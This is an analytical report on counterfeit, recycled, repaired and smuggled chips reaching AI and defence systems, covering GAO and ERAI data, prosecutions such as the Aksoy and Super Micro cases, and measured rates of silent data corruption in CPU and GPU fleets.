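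GAO warned that its sample could not show how widespread counterfeiting is, even though the result was twelve out of twelve. GAO chose among the lowest-priced offers and took the first seller that gave enough information to complete a purchase. Of the 396 sellers that responded, 334 were in China, and all 16 purchases came from there. In the second category, no genuine part with the requested date existed, so an honest seller could only have declined. Only the seven purchases in the first category could have produced a genuine part as ordered. Even if those seven had been a random sample of the market, a result of seven out of seven would rule out only counterfeit shares below about 65% at the 95% confidence level.

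SMT also sells hard-to-find parts, so it competes with the sellers whose parts it judged. For several purchases, though, the original manufacturers confirmed that the dates on the parts were impossible, so bias is unlikely in those cases.

The laboratory ran up to nine tests on each purchase, covering appearance, dimensions, materials, internal structure and how well the leads took solder. No test involved powering on a chip and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. GAO's results are therefore good evidence that the parts had false identities, but almost no evidence of how many would have computed incorrectly.

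### ERAI's yearly counts

More recent figures come from ERAI, a company that collects reports of suspect parts from the electronics trade and circulates them as warnings. Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report* counts 1,055 parts reported in 2024, the most since 2015, and Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* counts 748 for 2025. Most of the drop is due to a batch of 248 counterfeit fan assemblies that the US government reported in May 2024. Excluding the fans, the total fell by 7.4%.

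The total also includes parts that nobody has shown to be counterfeit. In 2025, 31% of entries were "nonconforming", meaning the part failed some requirement, and about 69%, or roughly 515 entries, were suspect counterfeits. ERAI classes each part as new to its records or previously reported, so an entry seems to describe a type of part rather than a single chip. One entry may cover thousands of chips, so the counts cannot be compared directly with the Senate's figure of one million.

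Programmable logic, which is common in embedded AI, was the largest category in 2025, with more than 15% of entries, and Xilinx was the most reported brand. In 2024, however, analogue chips led among the chip categories and Xilinx was fifth.

Obsolete parts made up 60% of entries in 2025, and parts still in production made up 36%. The in-production share was 27% in 2024, but the rise may be an artefact of one batch of fans. If ERAI did not class the fans as in production, removing them would bring the 2024 share to nearly 36%. In 2024, parts readily available from authorised sources appeared more than twice as often as parts with long delivery times. Avoiding obsolete or scarce chips therefore gives limited protection, and a buyer who goes outside the authorised channel for a lower price on current hardware can still receive a counterfeit.

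Supermicro, which makes many of the servers that house AI accelerators, was among the brands that ERAI recorded for the first time in 2025. Akhoundov lists only the company's name, with no product, quantity or type of defect. The entry might concern a server board, but it is weak evidence that counterfeiters have turned to AI servers, because Supermicro also sells power supplies and other accessories, and the same list includes makers of connectors and of the Raspberry Pi hobby computer.

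Reports to ERAI had tended to rise and fall with global chip sales, but they did not rise in 2025, when sales grew by about 26%. As a possible explanation, Akhoundov suggests that about 35% of the growth came from high-end AI parts, which are harder to counterfeit because they are complex and subject to regulatory controls. Akhoundov has not tested this explanation, and by ERAI's own figures it could account for only part of the gap between sales and reports, because the other 65% of the growth amounts to about 17% of the previous year's sales. Sales are also measured in dollars, so a few very expensive accelerators add a lot of revenue without adding many chips that anyone could counterfeit or report.

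Some kinds of counterfeit AI chips are more plausible than others. Copying the design of a leading GPU is extremely difficult, but selling a worn one as new requires no copying. Export controls give resellers a reason to do this because they make new accelerators scarce in some countries.

### Prosecutions

The largest recent criminal case involving counterfeit parts concerns network equipment, which connects the servers in a data centre. According to the Justice Department's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024), Onur Aksoy of Miami ran at least 19 companies and about 25 storefronts on Amazon and eBay. The companies imported tens of thousands of devices in counterfeit Cisco packaging from suppliers in China and Hong Kong and took in more than $100 million.

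Most of the devices were older, cheaper models, some of which previous owners had discarded. Counterfeiters in China altered them to pass for newer, more expensive ones. They often added pirated Cisco software and unreliable components, including some that defeated Cisco's authenticity checks.

The products often failed or malfunctioned, in some cases costing users tens of thousands of dollars. Buyers included hospitals, schools and government agencies. Investigators also found the devices in classified information systems and in platforms supporting fighter jets, the Apache helicopter and the B-52 bomber. The Defense Department's investigators mentioned flight simulators for the F-15 and the P-8, so some of this equipment was on the ground.

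Customs officers seized about 180 shipments bound for Aksoy's companies between 2014 and 2022, and Cisco sent seven letters demanding that the sales stop. Aksoy often kept ordering from the same supplier after a seizure. In July 2021 agents searched the warehouse and took 1,156 counterfeit devices with a retail value of more than $7 million. Aksoy pleaded guilty in June 2023, was sentenced in May 2024 to six and a half years in prison, and agreed to pay Cisco $100 million in restitution.

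In another case, Steve Kim of California sold the Defense Logistics Agency more than $3.5 million worth of counterfeit, used or surplus fan assemblies. He received three and a half years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Man Sentenced for Selling $3.5M in Counterfeit and Substandard Electronics*. When the agency asked where the fans came from, Kim supplied fake tracing documents, often signed with a false identity. Some of the fans were in, or on their way to, a nuclear submarine, an aircraft's laser system and a surface-to-air missile system, according to the Justice Department's *California Resident Steve H.S. Kim Sentenced*. Chips can overheat when the fans that cool them fail.

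Rogelio Vasquez dealt in remarked chips. According to In Compliance Magazine's *Businessman Receives Prison Sentence for Selling Counterfeit Integrated Circuits*, some of them went to a defence subcontractor, then to a contractor, and finally into a classified Air Force weapon system.

### Why the counts give no rate

The number of reports depends on four quantities:

reports = parts bought × share counterfeit × share of counterfeits detected × share of detections reported.

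Only the number of reports is public, and buyers can't infer the counterfeit rate from it alone. The same number can result from rates that differ by a factor of ten. Suppose a group of companies buys 100,000 parts, of which 1% are counterfeit. If the companies detect a fifth of the counterfeits and report a tenth of what they detect, they file 20 reports. They would also file 20 if only 0.1% of the parts were counterfeit but they detected 40% of the counterfeits and reported half of those.

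Neither the Senate's figures nor ERAI's include the number of parts bought. Raytheon told the Senate committee that it alone issued hundreds of thousands of purchase orders a year. The 1,800 cases, which came from several contractors over two years, equal less than half a percent of the orders Raytheon would issue in that length of time. But many of those orders would have been for goods other than chips, and one order can cover thousands of parts, so the comparison gives only a rough sense of scale.

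The number of counterfeits found depends on who inspects and how thoroughly. Raytheon did not find the suspect transistors in its night-vision units until the committee alerted it. A US Commerce Department survey of 387 companies and organisations found 9,356 counterfeit incidents in 2008, up from 3,868 in 2005. The increase may reflect more counterfeiting or more careful inspection. Some counterfeits also pass buyers' tests. In ERAI's 2025 data, about a quarter of suspect counterfeits had passed an electrical test.

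Reporting is mostly voluntary and very uneven. Senator Carl Levin, the committee's chairman, said the vast majority of the 1,800 cases appear never to have reached the Defense Department or the police. *Counterfeit Chinese Parts Slipping into US Military Aircraft* recounts that the final report criticised gaps in the department's knowledge of how many counterfeits its systems contained and what effect they had. At ERAI, independent distributors and testing laboratories supplied about 80% of the 2025 entries, while chip makers supplied 4% and equipment makers under 1%. ERAI's breakdown has no category for cloud companies or other data-centre operators. If a company bought worn GPUs and quietly replaced them, the purchase would probably never appear in these figures.

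By late 2011, the Missile Defense Agency had inspected 51 independent distributors and judged 61% of them to pose a moderate or high risk of supplying counterfeits, because of poor stock control or weak proof of where their parts came from. The share of these distributors' chips that were counterfeit could be much lower.

### Few signs of silent faults

Investigators usually noticed these counterfeits because something visibly broke or looked wrong. Chips in the L-3 displays failed in the factory, the P-8A chip fell out of its socket, and Aksoy's customers complained of equipment that stopped working. The SH-60B case involved no malfunction. None of these accounts includes a chip that gave a wrong result in service while the system kept running normally.

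The closest example is another Missile Defense Agency incident. A voltage regulator, which supplies a steady voltage to other chips, malfunctioned during acceptance testing. The agency traced it to an unauthorised distributor, found markings and internal silicon that did not match the specification, and reworked 38 assemblies. Engineers caught the fault only because they were measuring the part's output against a known requirement. In service, a slightly wrong supply voltage could have slowed the chips that depended on it without triggering an alarm.

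The absence of silent faults from these records is only weak evidence that counterfeits do not cause them. To link such a fault to a counterfeit, somebody would have to notice a wrong result, trace it to a particular chip and examine the chip closely enough to discover its history. Defence contractors seldom have a reason to investigate while the equipment appears to work. These faults are even harder to detect in an AI system, because an odd decision may simply come from a poor model, and an engineer would usually suspect the software or the training data before the hardware.

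## Case reports: AI hardware bought, repaired and reused outside authorised channels

Used, repaired, rebuilt and smuggled AI accelerators are running AI models today, mostly in China, where American export controls prevent Nvidia from selling or supporting its best chips. The evidence comes mainly from journalists and prosecutors. Many of the buyers know they are getting second-hand or diverted hardware, unlike the defence contractors who received sanded chips and thought they were new. The reports support the claim that such chips get into AI systems, but none compares the chips' results with correct ones, so they offer only hints about whether the chips make more computing errors.

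### The Shenzhen repair trade

About a dozen small companies in China repair Nvidia AI chips that the United States bars from export there, according to *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a July 2025 Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. Reuters spoke to two of them, both in Shenzhen. The owners of one had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years, took on AI chips in late 2024 and then founded a separate company for them, which repairs up to 500 a month. The other switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them in 2025 and can handle up to 200 a month. Both work mainly on the H100 and also receive the older A100.

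The United States banned exports of both models to China in September 2022, before the H100 had gone on sale. An A100 in a Shenzhen workshop may have arrived legally before the ban, but an H100 there is almost certainly diverted. The repair trade is therefore good evidence that diverted accelerators are in use, because owners are unlikely to pay to repair chips they aren't using.

The repair figures are poor evidence of how often these accelerators fail. The two companies reported their own monthly figures anonymously, and gave only upper limits, which together come to 8,400 repairs a year. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many of these accelerators China has, and smuggled sales go unreported.

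The work includes testing software, repairing fans, finding faults in circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts. One company charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU, and the other charges about a tenth of the GPU's original price. Replacing a GPU costs much more. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo et al., 2026), a study of AI systems built from used parts, puts the secondary-market price of an H100 at $18,500.

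Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces a defective GPU during the warranty period, which is normally three years. It cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China, so workshops there repair chips that an American company would send back to Nvidia, and the chips return to service. They fix the fault the customer noticed, but any other faults and the wear in the rest of the chip remain.

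The larger company advertises a test room that imitates its customers' data centres and has space for 256 servers. If each server holds eight GPUs, the room has space for 2,048, about as many as the company can repair in four months. The company could therefore run a repaired GPU under load for weeks, which would expose crashes, overheating and many memory errors. Silent errors are harder to find because someone has to compare the GPU's results with known correct ones, and the services that Reuters lists do not include such a comparison. A short comparison could still miss a defective chip, since some of ByteDance's defective GPUs made errors only very rarely.

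Nvidia's spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and support was a "nonstarter, both technically and economically". The economic claim is hard to reconcile with customers paying up to $2,800 to keep one GPU running. The technical claim may be partly right, since owners without support lose Nvidia's diagnosis of hard faults and its replacements. But Nvidia has a legal and commercial interest in discouraging this market, and it offered Reuters no failure data.

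### Chips moved to new boards

Some workshops rebuild cards instead of repairing them. *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), an investigation by the American hardware review outlet Gamers Nexus, follows its reporters through Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan. They found repair shops that salvage processors from dead circuit boards and build cards with more memory than Nvidia's official models. One man they met regarded desoldering and reballing a GPU as no big deal. They also spoke to a Chinese national in the United States who buys graphics cards, removes the GPUs and ships them to companies in China.

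A salvaged processor has been removed from a board at least once, given new solder balls and soldered a second time. It then runs on a board and with memory chips that Nvidia never tested with it. The workshop's confidence probably comes from experience, because customers bring back cards that crash. But they have no reason to bring back a card that occasionally gets a multiplication wrong, so a repairer could work for years without learning how many such cards he had sold.

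*Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying a report by the Taiwanese trade newspaper Digitimes, describes similar reuse in larger machines. Demand for used A100s and H100s surged after Chinese regulators effectively stopped companies from buying the H20, a weaker accelerator that Nvidia designed to comply with the American rules. Firms strip down the used A100s and H100s and rebuild them into cheap machines for inference. An H100 has between three and almost seven times the AI performance of an H20, so even an old one can be attractive.

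Tom's Hardware adds that data centres are happy to pay for refurbished boards "even as reliability declines", but gives no figure for the decline. It says they accept this because inference can use less precise numbers than training. That is a weak reason to tolerate faulty hardware, because rounding changes every number slightly and predictably, while a hardware fault can make a single number wildly wrong.

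Reuse of this sort is not counterfeiting when the seller discloses it. *DumpsterCluster* and *Compute Regeneration through Re-Productization* (2026), which describes a new service robot built around one retired AI module, both present reuse as a way to get more value from old processors. Disclosure does not change how worn a chip is, but it gives a builder reason to test the chip, plan for spares and avoid critical uses.

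### How long AI chips last

Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. Some H100s and A100s in China had been running around the clock for years, which the sources said was raising failure rates. Babu and colleagues put the start of chip wear-out later, at 7 to 10 years.

The two estimates describe different events. A GPU needs repair when any part fails, including a fan, a solder joint or a power component on the board, and these can fail long before the transistors do. The sources may also be biased, because repairers mostly see GPUs that broke. Two to five years is therefore a plausible time to the first visible failure of a heavily used card, but a poor guide to when its arithmetic becomes unreliable.

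Error logs show more systematically which parts cause trouble. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, analysed 855 days of logs from Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 Nvidia A40, A100 and H100 GPUs. They found that memory went more than 30 times as long between errors as the rest of the GPU hardware. The weakest component was a small processor that takes over some GPU control work from the server's main processor. More than 99% of its errors left the GPU unusable until someone restarted the machine.

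The comparison makes the memory look somewhat more reliable than it is, because Delta's logs omit the single-bit errors that its error-correcting codes repair. The logs also omit arithmetic errors, because no such code covers them. Delta's GPUs were recent models in a professionally run centre, and Cui and colleagues did not study how error rates change over a GPU's life.

During a test period on Delta, a reported memory error that the GPU had failed to contain persisted for 17 days because no monitoring system prompted staff to reset the GPU. An owner who bought chips through a broker may have worse monitoring than a university supercomputing centre, and could therefore miss even errors that the hardware reports.

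Owners often part with GPUs for reasons other than physical wear. In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, the lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar argues that an accelerator may stay competitive in the most demanding work for only one or two years, although companies depreciate it over five or six. H100 rental prices fell from a peak of more than $8 an hour to about $2.10 in December 2025. Newer chips do more computation for the same electricity, so an owner with a limited power supply can gain by replacing GPUs that still work.

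This is partly reassuring about used chips, because a GPU sold for using too much electricity has not shown any fault. But owners, unlike buyers, know which of their machines give trouble. Suppose a company has 10,000 GPUs and ten of them silently corrupt data, in line with Meta's rate of about one per thousand. If the company sells 1,000 GPUs at random, the buyer should expect one faulty GPU. If its engineers have noticed odd results from all ten and include them in the sale, the buyer gets ten, which is ten times the original fleet's fault rate without any extra wear.

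A warranty has the opposite effect, because the company could return the ten faulty chips to Nvidia and sell a batch with a lower proportion of faults than the fleet it came from. Owners of restricted chips in China can't do this. Their obvious alternatives are to sell a faulty chip or send it to a workshop, and both keep it in circulation.

### A year with 128 second-hand GPUs

The best record of how used AI chips behave in service comes from Cao and colleagues, mostly at the University of Cambridge. They built a cluster of 128 used Nvidia V100s, a data-centre GPU that went on sale in 2018 for $10,000. They paid about $200 each in 2024, and by March 2026 the price was about $60. The server processors, circuit boards and network cards were also second-hand. The researchers stress-tested the GPUs before installation, removed any that were unsuitable, and provided 10% more than they needed.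 The cluster then ran language models for a year, and the researchers recorded every incident that affected the service.

| Incident | Number in one year | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reset of the connection between a GPU and its server | 32 | Restart |
| Reset for software reasons | 18 | Restart |
| Failed server processor | 5 | Replacement |
| Failed network card | 2 | Replacement |
| Failed GPU | 1 | Replacement |

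Cao and colleagues report a device failure rate of about 6.25% a year by dividing all eight replacements by the 128 GPUs, although some of the replaced devices were not GPUs. Only one GPU failed, a rate of 0.8%, but with a single failure the underlying rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 4%. Five of the 32 used server processors (two sockets in each of the cluster's 16 servers) failed, which is about 16% in a year.

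The GPUs failed far less often than the Shenzhen estimate implies. If GPUs typically needed a repair after two to five years and failed at a steady rate, 18% to 39% would fail each year, well above the highest rate consistent with Cao and colleagues' result. Screening probably explains part of the gap, because the researchers had removed the worst GPUs, which a buyer who skipped the stress test would have installed. The V100 is also older and uses less power than the H100, and a year of serving language models may wear a GPU less than years of training them. Used GPUs do not seem especially likely to fail if the buyer tests them carefully before installing them.

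How likely the hardware is to compute wrongly is still unknown. Cao and colleagues measured speed, cost, carbon emissions and service interruptions. A GPU that occasionally returned a wrong number without crashing would not have interrupted the service, and the speed measurement would have included the words it helped generate whether or not they were right.

Old GPUs also increase the number of chips that each answer depends on. A V100 of the type they used has 16 gigabytes of memory, too little for a large language model, so the researchers spread a 70-billion-parameter model over as many as 80 GPUs in a row. Every piece of text that the model produces passes through all of them. At Meta's rate of one silently faulty device per thousand, the chance that a row of 80 contains at least one is

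1 − 0.999⁸⁰ ≈ 7.7%,

compared with 0.8% for the eight newer GPUs that can run the same model. If used chips were ten times as likely to be faulty, the chance for the row of 80 would rise to 55%. The tenfold factor is invented, but the first calculation does not depend on it. Even if used chips were exactly as reliable as new ones, a system that needs ten times as many of them would be about ten times as likely to contain a bad one.

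The researchers recommend using such clusters for inference, not training. A training run lasts weeks, and a device that fails partway through can force the whole system back to an earlier saved state. Silent faults are another reason to avoid training on these clusters, because an error in training can end up in the model's weights, while an error during inference usually spoils one answer at a time.

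### Fake graphics cards

The fakes that get the most attention have no working processor. TechSpot's *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies* (2026) gives more detail on the plastic processor that Nasir described. The RTX 4090 is a powerful gaming card that people also use for AI. A Chinese hardware dealer known as Brother Zhang bought one second-hand for 1,500 yuan, about $221. The processor had the right model number, but the lettering was in the wrong font, a code on it indicated a 2030 manufacturing date, and the square barcode was missing. The memory chips were also fake.

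A Russian case from October 2026 involved a better-made fake. According to Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project*, a customer paid 30,000 roubles for a bare RTX 4090 circuit board, hoping to have it repaired. The card could not easily run without its cooler, so the buyer had little chance to test it before paying. A repair specialist then found that the processor and memory chips were realistic dummies.

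The trade in salvaged processors may supply the boards for such fakes, though this is unproven. When someone removes a graphics card's processor to ship it to China, an authentic board is left over, and a scammer needs little more than that to make a fake.

Cards like these cannot compute at all, so they pose almost no risk of silent errors. Both buyers also paid far less than a working card costs, and one expected a broken card. A company assembling an AI server would discover the fraud before running a model on it. The buyer loses money, but these cards should not be counted among the unreliable chips in AI systems.

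A more worrying type of fake contains a real GPU from an older card. TechSpot reports that in 2025 a Chinese technician found processors from the RTX 3080 or 3090, the previous generation, in three of the four RTX 4090s he had received for repair. Four faulty cards from one workshop cannot show how common this is. An RTX 3090 processor, probably a used one, could run a model on a suitable board, though more slowly than the buyer expected. A speed benchmark would expose the false model number but would not test whether the results were correct.

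Worn genuine chips are the main concern because their faults are hard to detect. A recycled H100 can start normally, report the correct model and pass a quick test even if ageing has left it with a circuit path that is sometimes too slow. Public reports of counterfeit AI hardware are biased towards less dangerous cases, because a plastic processor makes a good news story and a slightly slow transistor is almost impossible to see.

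### Dummy servers and missing serial numbers

The largest recent smuggling case involves complete, new servers. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be their final user. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. At least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

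The prosecutors allege that the group filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers to show Super Micro's auditors. In August 2025 the auditors recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Before a government inspection that December, a security camera filmed one of the defendants, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, and an associate loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and attaching them to replicas and boxes.

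Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026, Reuters reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (AsiaOne, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which has cut ties with all three.

If the 2,107 servers in the audit each stood in for a real server with eight GPUs, the missing servers held about 17,000 GPUs, slightly more than Meta used to train Llama 3 405B. One smuggling operation could have equipped a large training cluster. Of the cases in this section, this one provides the strongest evidence that diverted chips reach AI systems in large numbers.

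This case gives much less reason to think that the chips compute incorrectly. The hair dryer heated stickers, boxes and replicas, while the real servers had already left in working order, as far as anyone knows. The extra journey and repacking could loosen a connection or crack a joint, but a commercial shipment faces similar hazards.

The lost paperwork may matter more over time. The dummy servers would pass an audit only if their stickers matched the serial numbers of the real ones. Super Micro's records would then place the real servers in a Southeast Asian warehouse while someone in China was using them. If the manufacturer later traced silent errors to a bad batch, it would not know whom to warn, and the owner could hardly contact it to ask. Ordinary owners can also lose warranty cover when a machine changes hands. NVIDIA's warranty for the DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer, applies only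 to the original purchase.

Relabelling also separates a chip from its records. In the case of the false "SANDKYAN" labels, an undercover agent watched workers relabel GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse on May 12, 2025, and federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day, according to the local news site Covering Katy. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that another defendant helped recruit people to inspect the mislabelled GPUs for a Hong Kong logistics company. Gamers Nexus describes a smuggler who drove around the western United States with a GPU testing rig in his Prius. Such checks can catch a dummy or a dead card, which helps explain why crude fakes turn up in sales to individual bargain hunters. A test in a car is unlikely to detect a GPU that makes one mistake a day.

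Reports of other cases detail the route but not the condition of the hardware. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports the arrest of a Californian reseller, Greg Lui, whom prosecutors accuse of sending servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. In one transaction he allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with newer B300 chips entered China, according to EconoTimes. In all these cases the buyers seem to have paid for and received new equipment.

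The repair trade and the smuggling cases therefore involve different risks. Smuggled new servers increase the number of diverted chips, but not obviously the number of faulty ones. A few years later, some of those GPUs will need repair without a warranty or manufacturer support. They will then be worn, reworked chips, which are a concern because of how chips physically age.

### Military buyers

Public tenders show that the Chinese military and government have bought Nvidia chips that the United States bans from export to China, according to the Reuters report on the repair trade. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that smuggling also reaches Russia. Gamers Nexus notes that Nvidia says it does not sell GPUs to Russia, but that they get there anyway.

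The case most clearly linked to weapons involves much smaller chips. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan indicts 10 for smuggling US military-grade chips to China* described charges against ten company leaders over military-grade parts from Texas Instruments and Analog Devices. The orders allegedly used the name of Taiwan's defence research institute, and the exporters declared that the chips were made in Taiwan. Investigators believe the chips went to Chinese research units that build missiles and military radar.

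Manufacturers ship these parts only after the buyer states who will use them. A forged order in the institute's name would satisfy that rule, which suggests that the chips were new and genuine but had a false destination and country of origin. If so, they should work as well as the same parts in a Taiwanese radar. A diverted chip in a weapon may therefore be more reliable than a counterfeit bought through ordinary purchasing, like the ones in the American aircraft.

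The use and condition of the Chinese military's GPUs are harder to establish. A tender shows that a buyer wanted a particular model, and sometimes that a supplier won the contract. It does not show whether the GPU went into a weapon, a research laboratory or an office server, or whether the supplier delivered a new H100 or one repaired in a Shenzhen workshop after use in a commercial data centre.

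## Observation of data centres: how often ordinary chips fail silently

Chips that large companies buy new, test carefully and monitor in service also silently give wrong results. Operators of ordinary servers have found such faults in between one in 2,800 and one in 1,000 processors. Among GPUs that train AI models, about three in 1,000 are found to be silently faulty per year of use. These rates are the baseline for judging recycled and diverted chips, for which no such count exists.

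### Server processors

The early evidence is about central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers. Meta puts the historical rate of bit flips caused by stray particles at one fault per million devices, but in 2021 Meta and Google both reported far more silent errors than particles could explain.

Meta ran a large library of test programs across its servers to look for silent data corruptions (SDCs). It reported "hundreds of CPUs detected for SDCs in hundreds of thousands of machines" (quoted in Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*), or very roughly one faulty CPU per thousand machines. One of the faulty machines occasionally calculated the size of a file as zero, which caused a database to lose files.

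Google engineers Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) reported a similar problem in *Cores that don't count*, finding a few "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines. A core is one of the independent processors on a CPU, and a mercurial core works normally except for an occasional wrong result, which they traced to small manufacturing defects. Some of these cores failed only on rarely used instructions. Google's and Meta's rates agree only to within an order of magnitude, partly because Google counted cores and Meta counted CPUs. Neither company published exact numbers.

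Wang and colleagues measured the rate much more precisely at Alibaba Cloud. Over 32 months they tested more than a million CPUs in 28 data centres, using the chip maker's 633 test programs, which imitate cloud software and check the results. They found silent faults in 3.61 of every 10,000 CPUs, or about one in 2,800, and the manufacturer confirmed each case. The true share is probably higher, because Alibaba's engineers also found silent faults that the tests had missed.

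The rate varied more than a hundredfold across nine chip designs, from 0.08 to 9.3 per 10,000, and newer designs were no better than older ones. A study of the effect of recycling would therefore have to compare recycled and new chips of the same model, because a tenfold difference between a used chip of one design and a new chip of another could come entirely from the designs.

For AI accelerators, people usually quote Meta's 2025 figure of one silent fault per thousand devices. Meta gives no fleet size for this figure, and it matches what the company found in CPUs four years earlier, so it may not be a separate measurement of GPUs.

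### Training runs

AI training gives better evidence about accelerators, because thousands of them work on one job for weeks and engineers investigate when something goes wrong. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta counted 466 interruptions during 54 days of training, 419 of them unexpected. As Ma and colleagues note, Meta attributed six of the unexpected interruptions (1.4%) to silent data corruption.

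Google expected silent corruption to affect the training of its Gemini models "every week or two", according to *Gemini* (2023). It trained the largest model, Gemini Ultra, on a large fleet of TPUs, its own AI accelerators, in several data centres. Google did not say how many chips it used, so its estimate cannot be converted to a rate per chip.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a later run on several groups of 8,960 TPUs. Whenever the training metrics looked suspicious, the system immediately repeated the step and compared the results. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats confirmed a hardware error, or about one corrupted step in 6,700. Google has not said how many chips were responsible, and a single faulty TPU can corrupt several steps before the system excludes it. Excluding a faulty TPU took a few minutes in this run and many hours in earlier ones.

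*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance paper, describes a system that checks selected calculations during training and repeats the doubtful ones. Over 35 million GPU-hours, on jobs of up to around 10,000 GPUs, the system detected 18 incidents of silent corruption and traced them to 13 faulty GPUs.

The Llama 3 and ByteDance figures can be compared in GPU-years. If all 16,000 of Meta's GPUs ran for the whole 54 days, they accumulated about 20.7 million GPU-hours, or about 2,400 GPU-years, against about 4,000 for ByteDance.

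| Count | Number | Per 1,000 GPU-years |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3: interruptions attributed to silent corruption | 6 | 2.5 |
| ByteDance: silent corruption incidents | 18 | 4.5 |
| ByteDance: faulty GPUs | 13 | 3.3 |

The ByteDance and Llama 3 rates differ by less than a factor of two, and chance could explain the gap. The Llama 3 rate is based on only six events, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 5.5 incidents per 1,000 GPUs per year. For a job on 10,000 GPUs, ByteDance's rate is one incident every eight days, which fits Google's "every week or two". At the Llama 3 rate, a fleet would take about five months to reach Meta's figure of one fault per thousand devices.

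These rates are probably too low, the Llama 3 figure more so than ByteDance's. Meta counted an interruption only if somebody noticed a problem and attributed it to silent corruption. Of ByteDance's 18 incidents, only three caused a visible training failure, and the monitoring system caught the other 15. If the Llama 3 run had the same proportion and Meta noticed only the visible cases, the six interruptions would correspond to about 36 incidents. Meta ran its own checks, so the real number is probably smaller. ByteDance's system also has gaps. It does not cover every type of calculation, and the engineers later found another faulty GPU by other means.

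Silent faults also affect chips from Nvidia's competitors. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent corruption and memory access faults among the new problems that appeared at scale when Meta added AMD's MI350X accelerators to a fleet that had only Nvidia GPUs. Meta has since cut the rate of training failures to less than half its peak, but gives no separate rate for silent errors.

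### When the faults appear

A second-hand GPU enters its new owner's data centre partway through its life, so a baseline for used chips needs to show when silent failures appear. Zheng and colleagues recorded when each confirmed case at ByteDance surfaced. Tests before deployment caught 25%. Another 25% appeared in the first two months of service, 10% over the next four months, and 40% at around one year.

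Per month, that is about 12% of cases at first, 2.5% in the quiet period, and nearly 7% for the last group if it falls in the second half of the year. The shape resembles the bathtub curve, but the rate starts to rise after about a year, much earlier than the 7 to 10 years that physical estimates suggest.

One explanation is that intensive training wears out a chip's arithmetic circuits long before the chip fails completely. The GPU vendor's analysis supports this, as it points to electrical stress that gradually changes the circuits' resistance. Zheng and colleagues also found that a faulty GPU's error rate typically rose over time, which would be odd for a fixed manufacturing defect.

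Many of the defects may instead have been present from the start and gone unnoticed. Zheng and colleagues report that standard stress tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs, so passing such a test is weak evidence that a GPU was sound. Some of the cloud machines that Ma and colleagues studied passed their first checks and failed after being used for training, but they too may have been defective from the start. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, by Amazon researchers, also describes healthy machines that degrade through ageing and latent defects. The rising error rates are better evidence for ageing than the 40% figure, which could partly reflect when engineers began to look harder and rests on a few dozen GPUs at one company.

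Ageing and hidden defects both cause lasting faults, so they have the same consequence for a buyer. Every faulty GPU that Lei and colleagues' system identified made errors again later, after intervals of seconds to days. As ByteDance removed these GPUs, incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to five in the second. Removing GPUs would not have reduced errors caused by cosmic rays, which would have kept striking at the same rate.

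Most of these faults were in calculation, as theory predicts. Lei and colleagues examined eight faulty machines in detail and found that seven miscalculated. In the eighth, single bits flipped in a memory stack without triggering the error-correcting code that should have repaired them. Memory errors can therefore be silent too, though this is only one case.

### From a faulty chip to a faulty cluster

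A small fault rate per chip becomes a large risk for a cluster. If each chip has a probability *p* of being silently faulty, it is sound with probability 1 − *p*. All *N* chips are sound with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, provided that faults occur independently. The chance that the cluster contains at least one faulty chip is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

| Share of chips that are silently faulty | 16 chips | 128 chips | 1,000 chips |
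|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,800 (Alibaba's CPUs) | 0.6% | 4.5% | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 (Meta's figure) | 1.6% | 12% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 (an assumed tenfold rate) | 15% | 72% | over 99.9% |

Supply quality has little effect on whether a large cluster contains a bad chip. An operator with 1,000 authorised chips is already more likely than not to have at least one, and needs a way to find it. Supply matters most for small and medium clusters, where a tenfold rate makes a bad chip likely instead of unlikely. It also affects how many bad chips a large cluster has, since 1,000 chips would include about ten at the tenfold rate.

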